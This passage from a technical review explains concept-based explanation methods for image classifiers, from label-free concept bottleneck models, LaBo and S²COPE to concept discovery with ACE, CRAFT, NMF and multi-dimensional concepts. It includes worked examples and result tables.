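| Too similar to a class name | "a car", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Too similar to another phrase | "4 wheels", "a street" | 154 |
| Low CLIP scores on the training pictures | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Poor match between the trained unit and CLIP | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

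The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that are missing from the images, but it depends on what CLIP can detect in tiny images, which is not the same as what they show. Legs, for example, can't be missing from CIFAR-10, because it includes horses and deer.

In the third step, CLIP scores every training picture against every phrase, and these scores replace human labels. The researchers train a linear layer on the network's activations, with one unit per phrase, so that each unit's output follows CLIP's scores for its phrase. To measure how closely it does, they rescale the outputs and the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cube them and compute the cosine similarity. Cubing gives the clearest examples most of the influence, because a value of 3 becomes 27 while a value of 1 stays at 1. The fifth filter then removes any unit whose similarity is below 0.45 on held-out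 pictures.

Finally, a linear classifier predicts the class from these units. A penalty sets most of the classifier's weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The table gives the number of phrases and the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly.

| | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases used | 211 | 2,202 | 4,505 |
| Original network | 76.7 | 48.6 | 76.1 |
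| Original network with a sparse last layer | 76.0 | 38.5 | 74.4 |
| Label-free CBM | 74.3 | 43.7 | 72.0 |

The model loses two to five percentage points and uses none of CUB's attribute labels. A user can still correct its concept scores. When it mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, for example, setting the score for "a hat" to zero changed the answer to "strainer".

Oikarinen and colleagues expect the method to perform worse on data that CLIP handles poorly, and they recommend using expert labels, if they exist, for specialised data such as medical images. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the method to chest x-rays by taking phrases from GPT-4o and scores from a version of CLIP trained on medical images.

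### Choosing phrases and drawing boxes

LaBo, the method of Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, generates many more phrases and then selects from them. It collects 500 sentences per class from GPT-3, splits them into short phrases, removes class names and by default keeps 50 phrases per class. The sentences cost about $0.20 per class. LaBo builds up each class's selection greedily to maximise

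F = α × discriminability + β × coverage

where α and β set the balance between the two terms.

LaBo's discriminability score is higher for phrases that CLIP associates with only a few classes. LaBo averages a phrase's CLIP scores over the images of each class, divides each average by the total of the averages to get that class's share, and sums share × log(share) over the classes. With four classes, a phrase with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 scores −0.94, while a phrase with four equal shares scores −1.39, so the first phrase is more discriminative.

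LaBo's coverage score favours a varied selection of phrases. LaBo measures how similar each candidate phrase is to its closest match in the selection, and adds up these similarities. A selection of five versions of "red bill" would score poorly because candidates about wings or tails would have no close match.

LaBo feeds CLIP's scores directly into the final classifier, so it explains a new classifier built on CLIP rather than an existing network. Its phrases help most when training pictures are scarce. With one picture per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's activations. With all the training pictures, it was slightly less accurate, at 85.7% compared with 87.4%.

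VLG-CBM (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) takes its labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around each match for a phrase in a picture. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, explain that the boxes help discard doubtful matches. VLG-CBM can also train on cut-outs of the boxes, which discourages it from using the background. In the tests by Jeon and colleagues, its heat maps on CUB included the named part less often than those of the label-free CBM, although the boxes should tie each concept to its region.

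### What the language model leaves out

These methods mainly relax the first of the three assumptions behind predefined concepts, that the list includes the cue the model uses. A list of thousands of phrases is easy to produce and more likely to include that cue than a list of 112. The second assumption, that a label links a concept to its region, remains a problem. On CUB, covering the named part changed a label-free CBM's scores about as much as covering another part, and only VLG-CBM addresses this directly, by using bounding boxes. None of the three methods separates concepts that occur together.

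Even the first assumption is only partly relaxed, because GPT-3 receives just the class name. The list therefore reflects what people write about the class, not what the dataset shows or what the network has learned. It would include a hospital tag in the corner of an x-ray, or the paint scheme of an airline that dominates the photographs of one aircraft family, only by chance. The descriptions can also be too generic. One GPT-3 sentence about the Boeing 737-400 yields the phrases "long and slender fuselage", "tapered wings" and "small tail", which fit many other airliners.

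Some visible cues are also hard to put into words. Oikarinen and colleagues say that telling two species of snake apart may require fine patterns of this kind. They trace some of their model's errors to missing concepts, including one where the model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider.

The lists also include things that no photograph can show. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" in published lists for CUB that had already been filtered. For the Arctic tern, one of LaBo's three highest-weighted phrases is that the bird breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia. CLIP may match this phrase to pictures of terns because it was trained on text that mentions both the bird and these places. The phrase then acts as another name for the species and explains nothing about the picture, but a filter for class names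 won't remove it.

The list also changes from one run to the next. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated a new list for ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed, but the explanations for the same pictures used partly different concepts and weights. Changing the probe dataset has a similar effect. Since the accuracies are nearly equal, they can't be used to choose between the explanations.

### Whether people agree with the scores

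Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowdworkers the ten pictures that most activated each of the 4,505 units in their label-free CBM for ImageNet, and asked whether the unit's name matched them. The workers agreed or strongly agreed in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for units of the original network, which CLIP-Dissect had named automatically. Four of the researchers repeated the test on a smaller sample without knowing which model each unit came from. They gave lower ratings than the crowdworkers but also preferred the label-free CBM. The test can detect a wrong name, but not a unit that also responds to something else. For example, a unit named "red" would pass even if all ten pictures showed red triangles.

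The results for LaBo were much worse. Yang and colleagues took the five phrases with the largest weights for each of 20 classes per dataset and showed people the ten pictures that CLIP ranked highest for each phrase. Averaged over the 11 datasets, people thought the phrase applied to only 14.1% of these pictures. With phrases chosen at random from the candidates, the figure was 22.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that LaBo's selection method tends to pick more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match. On ImageNet alone, the selection method improved the ratings. The average is low partly because the CIFAR pictures have very low resolution.

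### Machine labels against expert labels

Debole and colleagues compared the methods with expert labels, giving every model the experts' list of concepts so that invalid phrases couldn't affect the results. They used CUB (112 attributes), CelebA (39 concepts) and Shapes3d (42 concepts), a set of computer-generated scenes. The class was gender in CelebA and whether the scene contains a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3d.

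They first compared each labeller's concepts with the experts' labels. The table gives precision (the share of a labeller's concepts that were also in the experts' labels) and then recall (the share of the experts' concepts that the labeller found), both as average percentages. LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures.

| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
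| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

Debole and colleagues suspect that the results on Shapes3d are poor because its artificial pictures differ from the models' training data. The high figures on CUB may be misleading. If the 112 attributes have the usual voted labels, a labeller that reported only what is visible should often disagree with them. The prompt for LLaVA also begins by stating the picture's class, so LLaVA can answer from what is generally true of the species without using the picture.

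Next, the researchers trained a model with each method and measured leakage with a score called LEAK. To compute it, they sorted the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlated with the class, weakest first, and predicted the class from the first concept, then the first two, and so on up to the full list. At each step, they trained one classifier on the true labels and another on the model's concept scores, and recorded how much better the second one did, counting negative differences as zero. LEAK is the average of these differences divided by the largest average possible.

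Suppose that, for three concepts, the classifiers score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with the true labels and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85 with the model's scores. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0 (the third is negative, so it counts as 0), which average 0.167. The largest possible average is 1 minus the mean of the true-label results, or 0.333. LEAK is the average gap divided by this maximum, or 0.5.

Each cell below gives class performance (the F1 score, which combines precision and recall), concept performance (AUC, a ranking accuracy) and LEAK. All three range from 0 to 1.

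| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| CBM with LLaVA's labels | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

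On all three datasets, the label-free CBM predicts the class almost as well as, or slightly better than, the CBM with expert labels, but its concept scores are far worse. The main exception is VLG-CBM's concept scores on CUB, which probably benefit because Grounding DINO agrees with the experts unusually closely on that dataset.

The concept figures are more useful for comparing models than as absolute values. Random guessing should give an AUC of 0.5, so a value of 0.25 would mean a model usually ranks pictures without the concept above pictures with it. It's hard to see why a model trained to follow CLIP would do that so consistently.

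LEAK values also need careful interpretation. On Shapes3d, VLG-CBM has the lowest value because its concept scores contain so little information that it can hardly predict the class. On CUB, each added concept brings the true labels closer to identifying the species, which leaves little room for the model's scores to predict it better. The value of 0.99 for LLaVA's labels on CelebA may come from the prompt. If the prompt stated the person's gender, which is the class, LLaVA's concept labels could easily reveal it.

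### Random phrases and the number of concepts in use

LaBo's F1 score on CUB was 0.27 with the experts' 112 concepts, although Yang and colleagues had reported 81.9% accuracy with LaBo's own, much longer list. The two tests also used different versions of CLIP. Debole and colleagues suspect, citing VLG-CBM, that a longer list carries more information about the class even if its phrases are meaningless. Tapli and colleagues' experiment with random strings of letters shows that this can happen.

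The LaBo experiments are consistent with this, though they are a weaker test because all the phrases described the classes. With all of ImageNet's training pictures, accuracy was 83.96% using phrases from the smallest version of GPT-3, 83.97% using phrases from the largest, and 84.07% using phrases from Wikipedia. The choice of list mattered almost as little for the label-free CBM on ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with ConceptNet, a database of related words, which meant looking up "great", "white" and "shark" separately for the great white shark. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. On CUB, however, it fell from 74.3% to 2.2%, because ConceptNet lacked concepts for names as specific as "Groove billed Ani".

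A small example shows how meaningless phrases can work. Suppose a picture has two activations, *a* and *b*, and the class depends only on *a*. Two random phrases happen to give the scores a + b and a − b. Neither measures *a*, but half their sum is

[(a + b) + (a − b)] / 2 = a

so a classifier that uses both phrases recovers exactly what it needs. A classifier limited to one phrase can't. With 768 activations, 768 phrases whose directions are independent are enough to recover everything, and LaBo's default for CUB is 50 phrases for each of 200 species, or 10,000.

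One remedy is to compare models at the same small number of effective concepts, meaning phrases with a non-zero weight for a given class. Debole and colleagues cite VLG-CBM for the view that this sparsity reduces leakage. The label-free CBM has 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, close to the limit of 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend for human readers. Without the sparsity restriction, its accuracy on Places365 rose from 43.7% to 48.3%, but in an ImageNet example the ten strongest concepts accounted for almost none of the decision.

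Using few phrases limits how much a classifier can recover by combining them, but doesn't show that the phrases are accurate. Five phrases that each act as another name for the Arctic tern would still meet a limit on the number of phrases. *AnyBottle* (2026) also aims for fewer concepts, but selects them from a pool of discovered ones. It adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for the model's current errors. It uses fewer concepts on easy pictures than on hard ones.

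### Learning to write better phrases from pictures

Because the language model never receives the pictures, *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) uses a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to describe each picture, and then trains it to write more useful descriptions. The training uses no class names, class labels or concept labels.

For each picture, the generator writes 16 descriptions. A frozen CLIP model then scores how well each description picks out its own picture from a batch of 1,300:

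R = log [exp(s / τ) / sum of exp(s′ / τ) over the batch]

Here *s* is the description's similarity to its own picture, *s*′ is its similarity to each picture in the batch (including its own), and τ is 0.07. In a batch of three pictures, a specific description with similarities of 0.30 to its own picture and 0.20 to each of the other two gets R = −0.39, while a vague one with a similarity of 0.28 to all three gets R = −1.10.

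Xiang and colleagues pair high-scoring descriptions with low-scoring ones, train the generator to make the higher-scoring one more likely, and repeat the process ten times. Then they freeze the generator and collect the phrases it writes about a dataset's training images. The last step, training a linear classifier on CLIP's scores for those phrases, is the only one that needs class labels.

The researchers trained the generator on 1,300 pictures of plants and animals and tested it on eight datasets, including skin lesions, CT scans and galaxies. They re-ran LaBo, the label-free CBM and two other methods with the same version of CLIP, and used Qwen3-VL for phrases in all but one. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly for four of the eight datasets.

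| Dataset | Best of the four other methods | Generator before training | S²COPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 82.1 | 74.8 | 85.1 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 71.0 | 65.3 | 79.3 |
| Galaxies (Galaxy10) | 53.6 | 54.1 | 66.5 |
| Gravitational-wave detector signals (Gravity Spy) | 83.1 | 60.8 | 83.6 |

S²COPE beat the best other method on each of the eight datasets, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Its average gain over the untrained generator was 14.6 points, which better isolates the effect of the feedback. But training also increased the number of distinct phrases the generator produced, and a longer list can raise accuracy regardless of what the phrases mean. Comparing lists of equal length would show how much of the gain comes from better concepts.

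Ten volunteers preferred the new descriptions to the untrained generator's in 96.4% of comparisons, and a language model used as a judge did so in 85.9%. These tests used only 39 pictures, which were not a random sample. They compared the wording of descriptions, so they don't show whether CLIP's scores for individual phrases are right.

An experiment with photographs of skin lesions is better evidence that the method can find cues nobody listed. In this dataset, coloured calibration patches appear beside benign lesions, and a classifier can learn to associate the patches with harmless lesions. The generator produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without any information about the patches. A list written from the words "benign" and "malignant" would probably not include such phrases.

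Xiang and colleagues used such phrases to flag and remove 6,463 training pictures. Of the flagged pictures, 95.5% had patches, and the filter found 83.4% of all pictures with patches. They then retrained the classifier and inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions that it had classified correctly. It called 59.9% of them benign, down from 74.9% before the filtering. However, the researchers chose the phrases using labels that showed which pictures came from the group with patches. Without such labels, someone reading the list would have to notice the phrases and suspect a problem.

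S²COPE relaxes the first assumption more than the other methods do, because its phrases come from pictures as well as general knowledge. But it can still find only cues that the generator can put into words and CLIP can recognise. The phrases also describe what the pictures contain, but they don't come from the activations of the network being explained.

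## Discovering concepts by clustering image regions and factorising activations

Concept discovery methods look for recurring groups or directions in the activations of the network under study. Nobody has to list concepts or label examples beforehand. A person names the results afterwards by looking at the image regions in each group. These methods can therefore reveal a cue that no one suspected, unless they discard it or blend it with something else.

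### Clustering segments with ACE

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which finds concepts for one class at a time. They applied it to the Inception-V3 network, using 50 training images from each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

ACE cuts each picture into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, because a texture may fit into a small segment while a whole object needs a large one. Each picture therefore gives 145 segments, and the 50 pictures give 7,250. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey and records the activations in a late layer. It uses the distance between two segments' activations as a measure of how different they look.

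K-means clustering sorts the segments into 25 groups. It assigns each segment to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats until the groups stop changing. ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 remain. It also drops groups that are rare in the class. A group stays if its segments come from more than half of the pictures, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. The thresholds of 50 and 100 presumably apply before trimming, since a trimmed group has at most 40 segments. Finally, ACE calculates a TCAV score for each remaining group, using its segments as examples of the concept.

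For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. An analyst choosing concepts for TCAV by hand might have tried "ball" and "hoop" and never thought of jerseys. For "police van", the tyres and the police lettering mattered but the asphalt didn't. For "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats.

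Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the important concepts are enough for the network to classify pictures. On 1,000 new pictures, keeping only the top five concepts preserved roughly 80% of the original accuracy, and removing those five made the network misclassify over 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. They then pasted examples of each class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank picture. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. The arrangement of the parts apparently matters little for many classes, which suits a method that analyses parts separately.

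ACE reduces the locality problem because the network receives each segment alone, so the birds' heads can't cause a group of tail segments to form. But segmentation can't separate a red triangle's colour from its shape. If all the triangles in a class are red, their group will represent both.

Because ACE filters out rare groups, it is more likely to find unsuspected cues that are typical of a class than those that explain a minority of its predictions. Suppose a hospital tag appears in 10 of 50 x-rays and forms one segment at each of the three scales. Its group has about 30 segments from a fifth of the pictures, so it fails all three tests and ACE discards it, whereas a tag on every x-ray of the class would pass.

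*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) lists further weaknesses. The user has to choose the layer, the method doesn't measure how much information is lost with the outliers, and each segment can belong to only one group. The grey surround may also bias the explanation, because the network may respond to the sharp outline it gives every segment. Ghorbani and colleagues report that some groups made no sense to people, though none of these were among the five most important for a class, and that others looked like duplicates. They found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea in one class, and couldn't say whether the network itself represents the three differently.

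### Concepts that are not groups of pixels

The duck-rabbit drawing can be seen as either animal, and which one a person sees depends partly on which way the eye seems to look. In *Do you see what I see?*, Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025) used this kind of ambiguity to test explanation methods. They used ChatGPT to help generate pictures in which two animals intermingle, such as a penguin hidden in a horse, and marked where each animal's eye is and which way it looks.

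When Newen and colleagues applied ACE, neither the eyes nor the gaze emerged as a concept. They show three examples for the class "bird". One contains nothing recognisable, one picks out dots on the wings, and one may show wings along with an irrelevant patch. They argue that ACE can't find something as abstract as gaze because it groups segments by appearance, and that later discovery methods share this limitation.

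To show that gaze matters, they fine-tuned several networks on pictures with an arrow for the gaze or a mark on the eye. Accuracy rose by over 20%, and marks in random places didn't produce the same gain. This shows that a network can use gaze when it is drawn into the picture, but not that the network used gaze without such help. If it didn't, ACE was right to leave gaze out. Supplying the gaze as numbers instead brought no detectable improvement, so part of the benefit may have come from the marks pointing to a useful region.

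A method that builds its concepts from image segments can return an eye, but it cannot represent "looks to the left", "has four legs" or "the handle is above the blade". Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only concepts that are groups of pixels.

### Splitting a crop between concepts

Clustering also struggles with a crop that shows two things at once. Factorisation avoids this by describing each crop as a mixture. Let *A* be a table of activations with one row per crop. The method looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

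A ≈ UW

Each row of *W* is a concept, written as a list of activations, and each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of *U* and *W* to be zero or greater.

Suppose a layer has three activations and two concepts, "wheel" = (1, 0, 2) and "window" = (0, 1, 1). A crop with one unit of each concept has the activations (1, 0, 2) + (0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 3). The table shows four crops, and the last column gives the group centre that represents each crop if k-means sorts the crops into two groups.

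| Crop | Activations | Weights (wheel, window) | K-means centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 4) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 3.5) |
| 2 | (0, 3, 3) | (0, 3) | (0.25, 2.5, 3) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5, 3.5) |
| 4 | (0.5, 2, 3) | (0.5, 2) | (0.25, 2.5, 3) |

K-means must assign crop 3 to a single group, and the grouping with the smallest error puts it with the pure wheel crop. The explanation then omits the window in crop 3, and the centre of the "wheel" group includes some window. Factorisation gives crop 3 equal amounts of wheel and window and rebuilds all four crops exactly, whereas the k-means centres leave a total squared error of 2.125. Real activations never fit this neatly, so factorising them also leaves an error.

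Excluding negative numbers makes the mixtures easier to read, because it rules out descriptions such as "two wheels minus a window". It also suits the many networks that set negative activations to zero. A program finds the tables by fixing *W* and solving for the best *U*, then fixing *U* and solving for the best *W*, and repeating. Each step has a best answer, but the whole procedure may stop at a solution that isn't the best overall.

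Factorisation still needs crops in which the concepts vary separately. If every crop had equal amounts of wheel and window, with weights of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the single concept (1, 1, 3) would rebuild them all perfectly. Random crops can help separate a wheel from a window, since some crops will contain only one of them, but they can't help separate the colour of a red triangle from its shape.

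### How CRAFT works

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) applies NMF to crops of the pictures that a network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because the goal is to explain the network and not the labels. It enlarges the crops to the input size and averages each activation over the image positions. Modern training already uses cropped pictures, so Fel, Picard and colleagues expect crops to cause fewer artefacts than segments on a grey background. However, a crop of a wheel will usually include some road, which the factorisation has to separate from the wheel.

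Late layers may merge several visual properties into one direction, because a classifier's activations for images of the same class become more similar towards its output. If the analyst cannot interpret a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. This yields sub-concepts, and the analyst can repeat the step until they are clear. The analyst no longer depends on a single layer but still has to judge when to stop.

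To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and lets the rest of the network calculate the class score *Y*. It repeats this many times with new multipliers and estimates the total Sobol index of each concept:

index of concept *i* = average variance of *Y* with all other multipliers fixed / total variance of *Y*

Suppose Y = 2m₁ + m₂, where the multipliers m₁ and m₂ each have a variance of 1/12. The two concepts then contribute 4/12 and 1/12 to the variance of Y, so their indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If instead Y = m₁m₂, each concept affects Y only when the other is present, and both indices are 4/7, or about 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because both include the joint effect.

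TCAV relies on gradients, which become noisier farther from the output. Fel, Picard and colleagues compared TCAV scores with Sobol indices as measures of concept importance. They removed concepts from the activations in order of importance, then added them back. On more than 100,000 images, the class score changed faster when they followed the order given by the Sobol indices.

The index has no sign, so a concept that counts against the class can look as important as one that supports it. For example, Y = 2m₁ − m₂ also gives 0.8 and 0.2. Another drawback is that the multipliers vary independently, even for concepts that always occur together, so some rebuilt activations may be unlike any the network computes for a real picture.

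CRAFT can also show where a concept lies in a picture. In the wheel-and-window example, as long as both weights are above zero, the best weights for the activations (a₁, a₂, a₃) are

wheel = (a₁ − a₂ + a₃) / 3

window = (−2a₁ + 5a₂ + a₃) / 6

Raising a₃ by 0.3 therefore raises the wheel weight by 0.1 and the window weight by 0.05. Real factorisations have no simple formula like this, because an iterative program computes the weights and some of them are zero. Fel, Picard and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which derives these rates of change from the conditions that the best weights must satisfy. The usual heat-map methods can then continue the calculation back to the pixels and draw a map for "wheel" rather than for the class.

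In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and something resembling ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. Few analysts would have put ski trousers on a list of concepts for "shovel". However, the name "ski trousers" is the researchers' interpretation of a set of image crops. They acknowledge that some concepts are hard to name and that confirmation bias can affect the choice of name. They also note that the factorisation may not be unique and needs enough pictures of the class.

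### Searching for a complete set

ACE and CRAFT find concepts first and then measure how much each one matters, so the set may lack something the network needs. Yeh and colleagues build their completeness score into the search. They train the concept vectors together with the small network that rebuilds the activations, and maximise

log probability of the true class + λ₁ × closeness to patches − λ₂ × similarity between concepts

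"Closeness to patches" is the average similarity between each concept vector and the image patches nearest to it. It pulls the vectors towards things that appear in the images, so that a person can look at the patches and name the concept. The last term pushes the vectors apart. Without these two terms, the search could return meaningless directions.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on synthetic pictures with up to 15 shapes each, where only five of the shapes determined the labels. They ran each method with five concepts, and eight people judged each method after seeing the ten patches nearest to each concept. The alignment score, computed without human judges, measures how well the concept vectors pick out the right shapes and has a maximum of 1.

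| Method | Correct shapes identified, out of 5 | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, using square patches | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| K-means | 3.75 | 0.86 |
| PCA | 3.88 | 0.88 |
| Completeness search | 5.0 | 0.98 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Neither PCA nor k-means uses the classifier's output, so nothing steers them towards the five shapes that matter. ACE does use the output, but through TCAV, which Yeh and colleagues say can miss concepts whose effect on the labels isn't linear. The test made discovery easier in one respect, because each shape appeared independently of the others with a probability of one half. The results therefore provide little evidence about shapes that usually appear together.

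On Animals with Attributes, the researchers searched for 70 concepts across all 50 classes together. When two vectors had a similarity above 0.95, they deleted one, which left 53, so the term that pushes vectors apart had evidently not prevented near copies. Searching across classes revealed shared cues, such as a grass texture that was important for "squirrel", "rabbit" and "bobcat". The set was more complete than those from the other methods, but much less complete when the researchers removed the first term from the search.

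### One problem under different constraints

K-means, PCA and NMF look like different techniques, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that all three solve the same problem. Each looks for a dictionary of concept vectors and a table of weights that together rebuild the activations with the smallest squared error. They differ in what they allow:

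- K-means gives each crop a weight of 1 for one concept and 0 for all the others.
- PCA requires the concept vectors to be at right angles but allows any weights, including negative ones.
- NMF allows any mixture without negative numbers.

Sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme, with a neural network that calculates the weights and a limit on how many may differ from zero.

Each constraint affects what the method can find. PCA, for instance, describes how the crops differ, so if every picture of a dog showed the head equally strongly, PCA would miss the head even if the classifier relied on it heavily. PCA can also reconstruct an activation as negative in a layer where activations can't be negative.

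Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes and three networks. The table gives the results for one network, ResNet50. Lower is better in every row except zero weights, where a higher figure means that each crop uses fewer concepts.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the rebuilt activations | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of weights that are zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
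| Change in concepts between subsets of the pictures | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Difference between real and rebuilt activations as a whole | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance of rebuilt activations from the nearest real ones | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The researchers prefer NMF as a compromise. On this network, it rebuilds the activations almost as well as PCA and its concepts are much more stable, though it isn't the sole best method in any row. K-means is the most stable but allows only one concept per crop. NMF did better on another network, EfficientNetV2, where its rebuilt activations, taken as a whole, were closest to the real ones (0.38, compared with 0.46 for k-means and 0.47 for PCA; lower is closer).

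These measures don't test whether a person can recognise the concepts. The errors are also large. If an error of 0.57 means that the missing part is 57% as long as the original activations, the concepts leave out 0.57² ≈ 32% of the squared length. The classifier may or may not use the missing part, so even a good dictionary needs a test of completeness.

A concept that helps to rebuild the activations does not necessarily matter to a class. Each concept's effect is easy to calculate in the last layer before the class scores, because each score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. If the three activations have the weights (0.5, −1, 1) for the class "bicycle", one unit of "wheel" adds 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5 to the score, and one unit of "window" adds −1 + 1 = 0. All of crop 4's bicycle score therefore comes from "wheel", even though the crop contains four times as much "window".

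Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that four existing attribution techniques give the best possible ranking of concepts in this layer, as judged by how fast the score changes when one removes or adds them. One of the four sets each concept to zero and records how far the score falls. TCAV does poorly because its score in this layer can only be 0 or 1. In their tests on ResNet50, both the concepts and the importance scores were generally better in later layers. However, networks also merge concepts in these layers, which is why CRAFT goes back to earlier ones.

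An analyst can apply the same calculation to a single picture to find which concept mattered most, a detail that an average over the whole class would hide. For "lemon", the texture of the peel came first in 90% of the pictures. When the top concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. It classified an orange as a lemon because of the peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

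### Concepts with more than one dimension

A single direction can represent only how much of something is present. The sky in a photograph can vary in both colour and brightness, so a plane may describe it better than a line. Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, therefore represents each concept by a subspace, which may be a line, a plane or a space with more dimensions. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) describes MCD and modifies it to make the concepts easier to understand.

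MCD treats the activations at each image position as one vector and groups vectors that lie close to a common subspace. PCA then finds the main directions within each group. Another subspace, orthogonal to all the concepts, holds whatever they don't cover. This splits every activation vector, and with it the class score, into one part per concept and a remainder.

For example, take a layer with four activations in which "sky" occupies the first two, "wing" the third and the remainder the fourth. A picture has the activations (2, 1, 3, 1), and the class "airliner" gives them the weights (1, −1, 2, 1). The contributions are

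- sky: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- wing: 3 × 2 = 6
- remainder: 1 × 1 = 1

and they add up to the class score of 8. The sum is always exact, whatever the concepts are, because the remainder absorbs anything they miss. Exactness is therefore no evidence that the concepts explain the class. One has to check how small the remainder is. MCD does this by measuring how much of the class's weight vector lies within the concept subspaces, which is a different quantity from the accuracy-based completeness of Yeh and colleagues. In an example that Grobrügge and colleagues illustrate, this completeness was 0.66.

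MCD's maps follow the coarse grid of the layer, so they look blocky and often don't match the outlines of objects. Grobrügge and colleagues' version, HU-MCD ("HU" for "human-understandable"), starts from regions drawn by the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network for outlining objects in pictures. It keeps every region that covers at least 1% of the picture, and sets the number of concepts to the average number of regions per picture.

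HU-MCD avoids ACE's grey surround by passing the region's mask through the network along with the picture. At each layer, it ignores activations that depend only on the hidden part. The first layer still receives the full picture, so a narrow band around each region stays visible and preserves the region's shape. HU-MCD trims the edge of masks that cover more than a quarter of the picture, because the outline of a large background would otherwise reveal the object in front of it.

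Grobrügge and colleagues compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes with 41 participants recruited online. Each participant saw a picture with one highlighted region and had to match the region to one of five concepts from the same class, each represented by example regions. Participants also marked the concepts they could recognise and described them in one or two words. The similarity scores compare the meanings of these descriptions.

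| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts recognised and given a unique description | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

MCD scored only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing one of five at random, although people recognised half of its concepts. The researchers explain that many of its concepts for a class looked alike, so people could name each one but not tell them apart.

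To test faithfulness, the researchers hid or revealed the concepts in 500 pictures in order of importance and measured the network's accuracy. When they hid concepts, accuracy fell fastest for HU-MCD. When they revealed concepts, HU-MCD did as well as MCD or better, while ACE's results were close to those of a random order. HU-MCD's concepts were therefore clearer without being visibly less faithful. The test covered one network and ten classes, and HU-MCD can score importance only in a layer that leads directly to the class scores.

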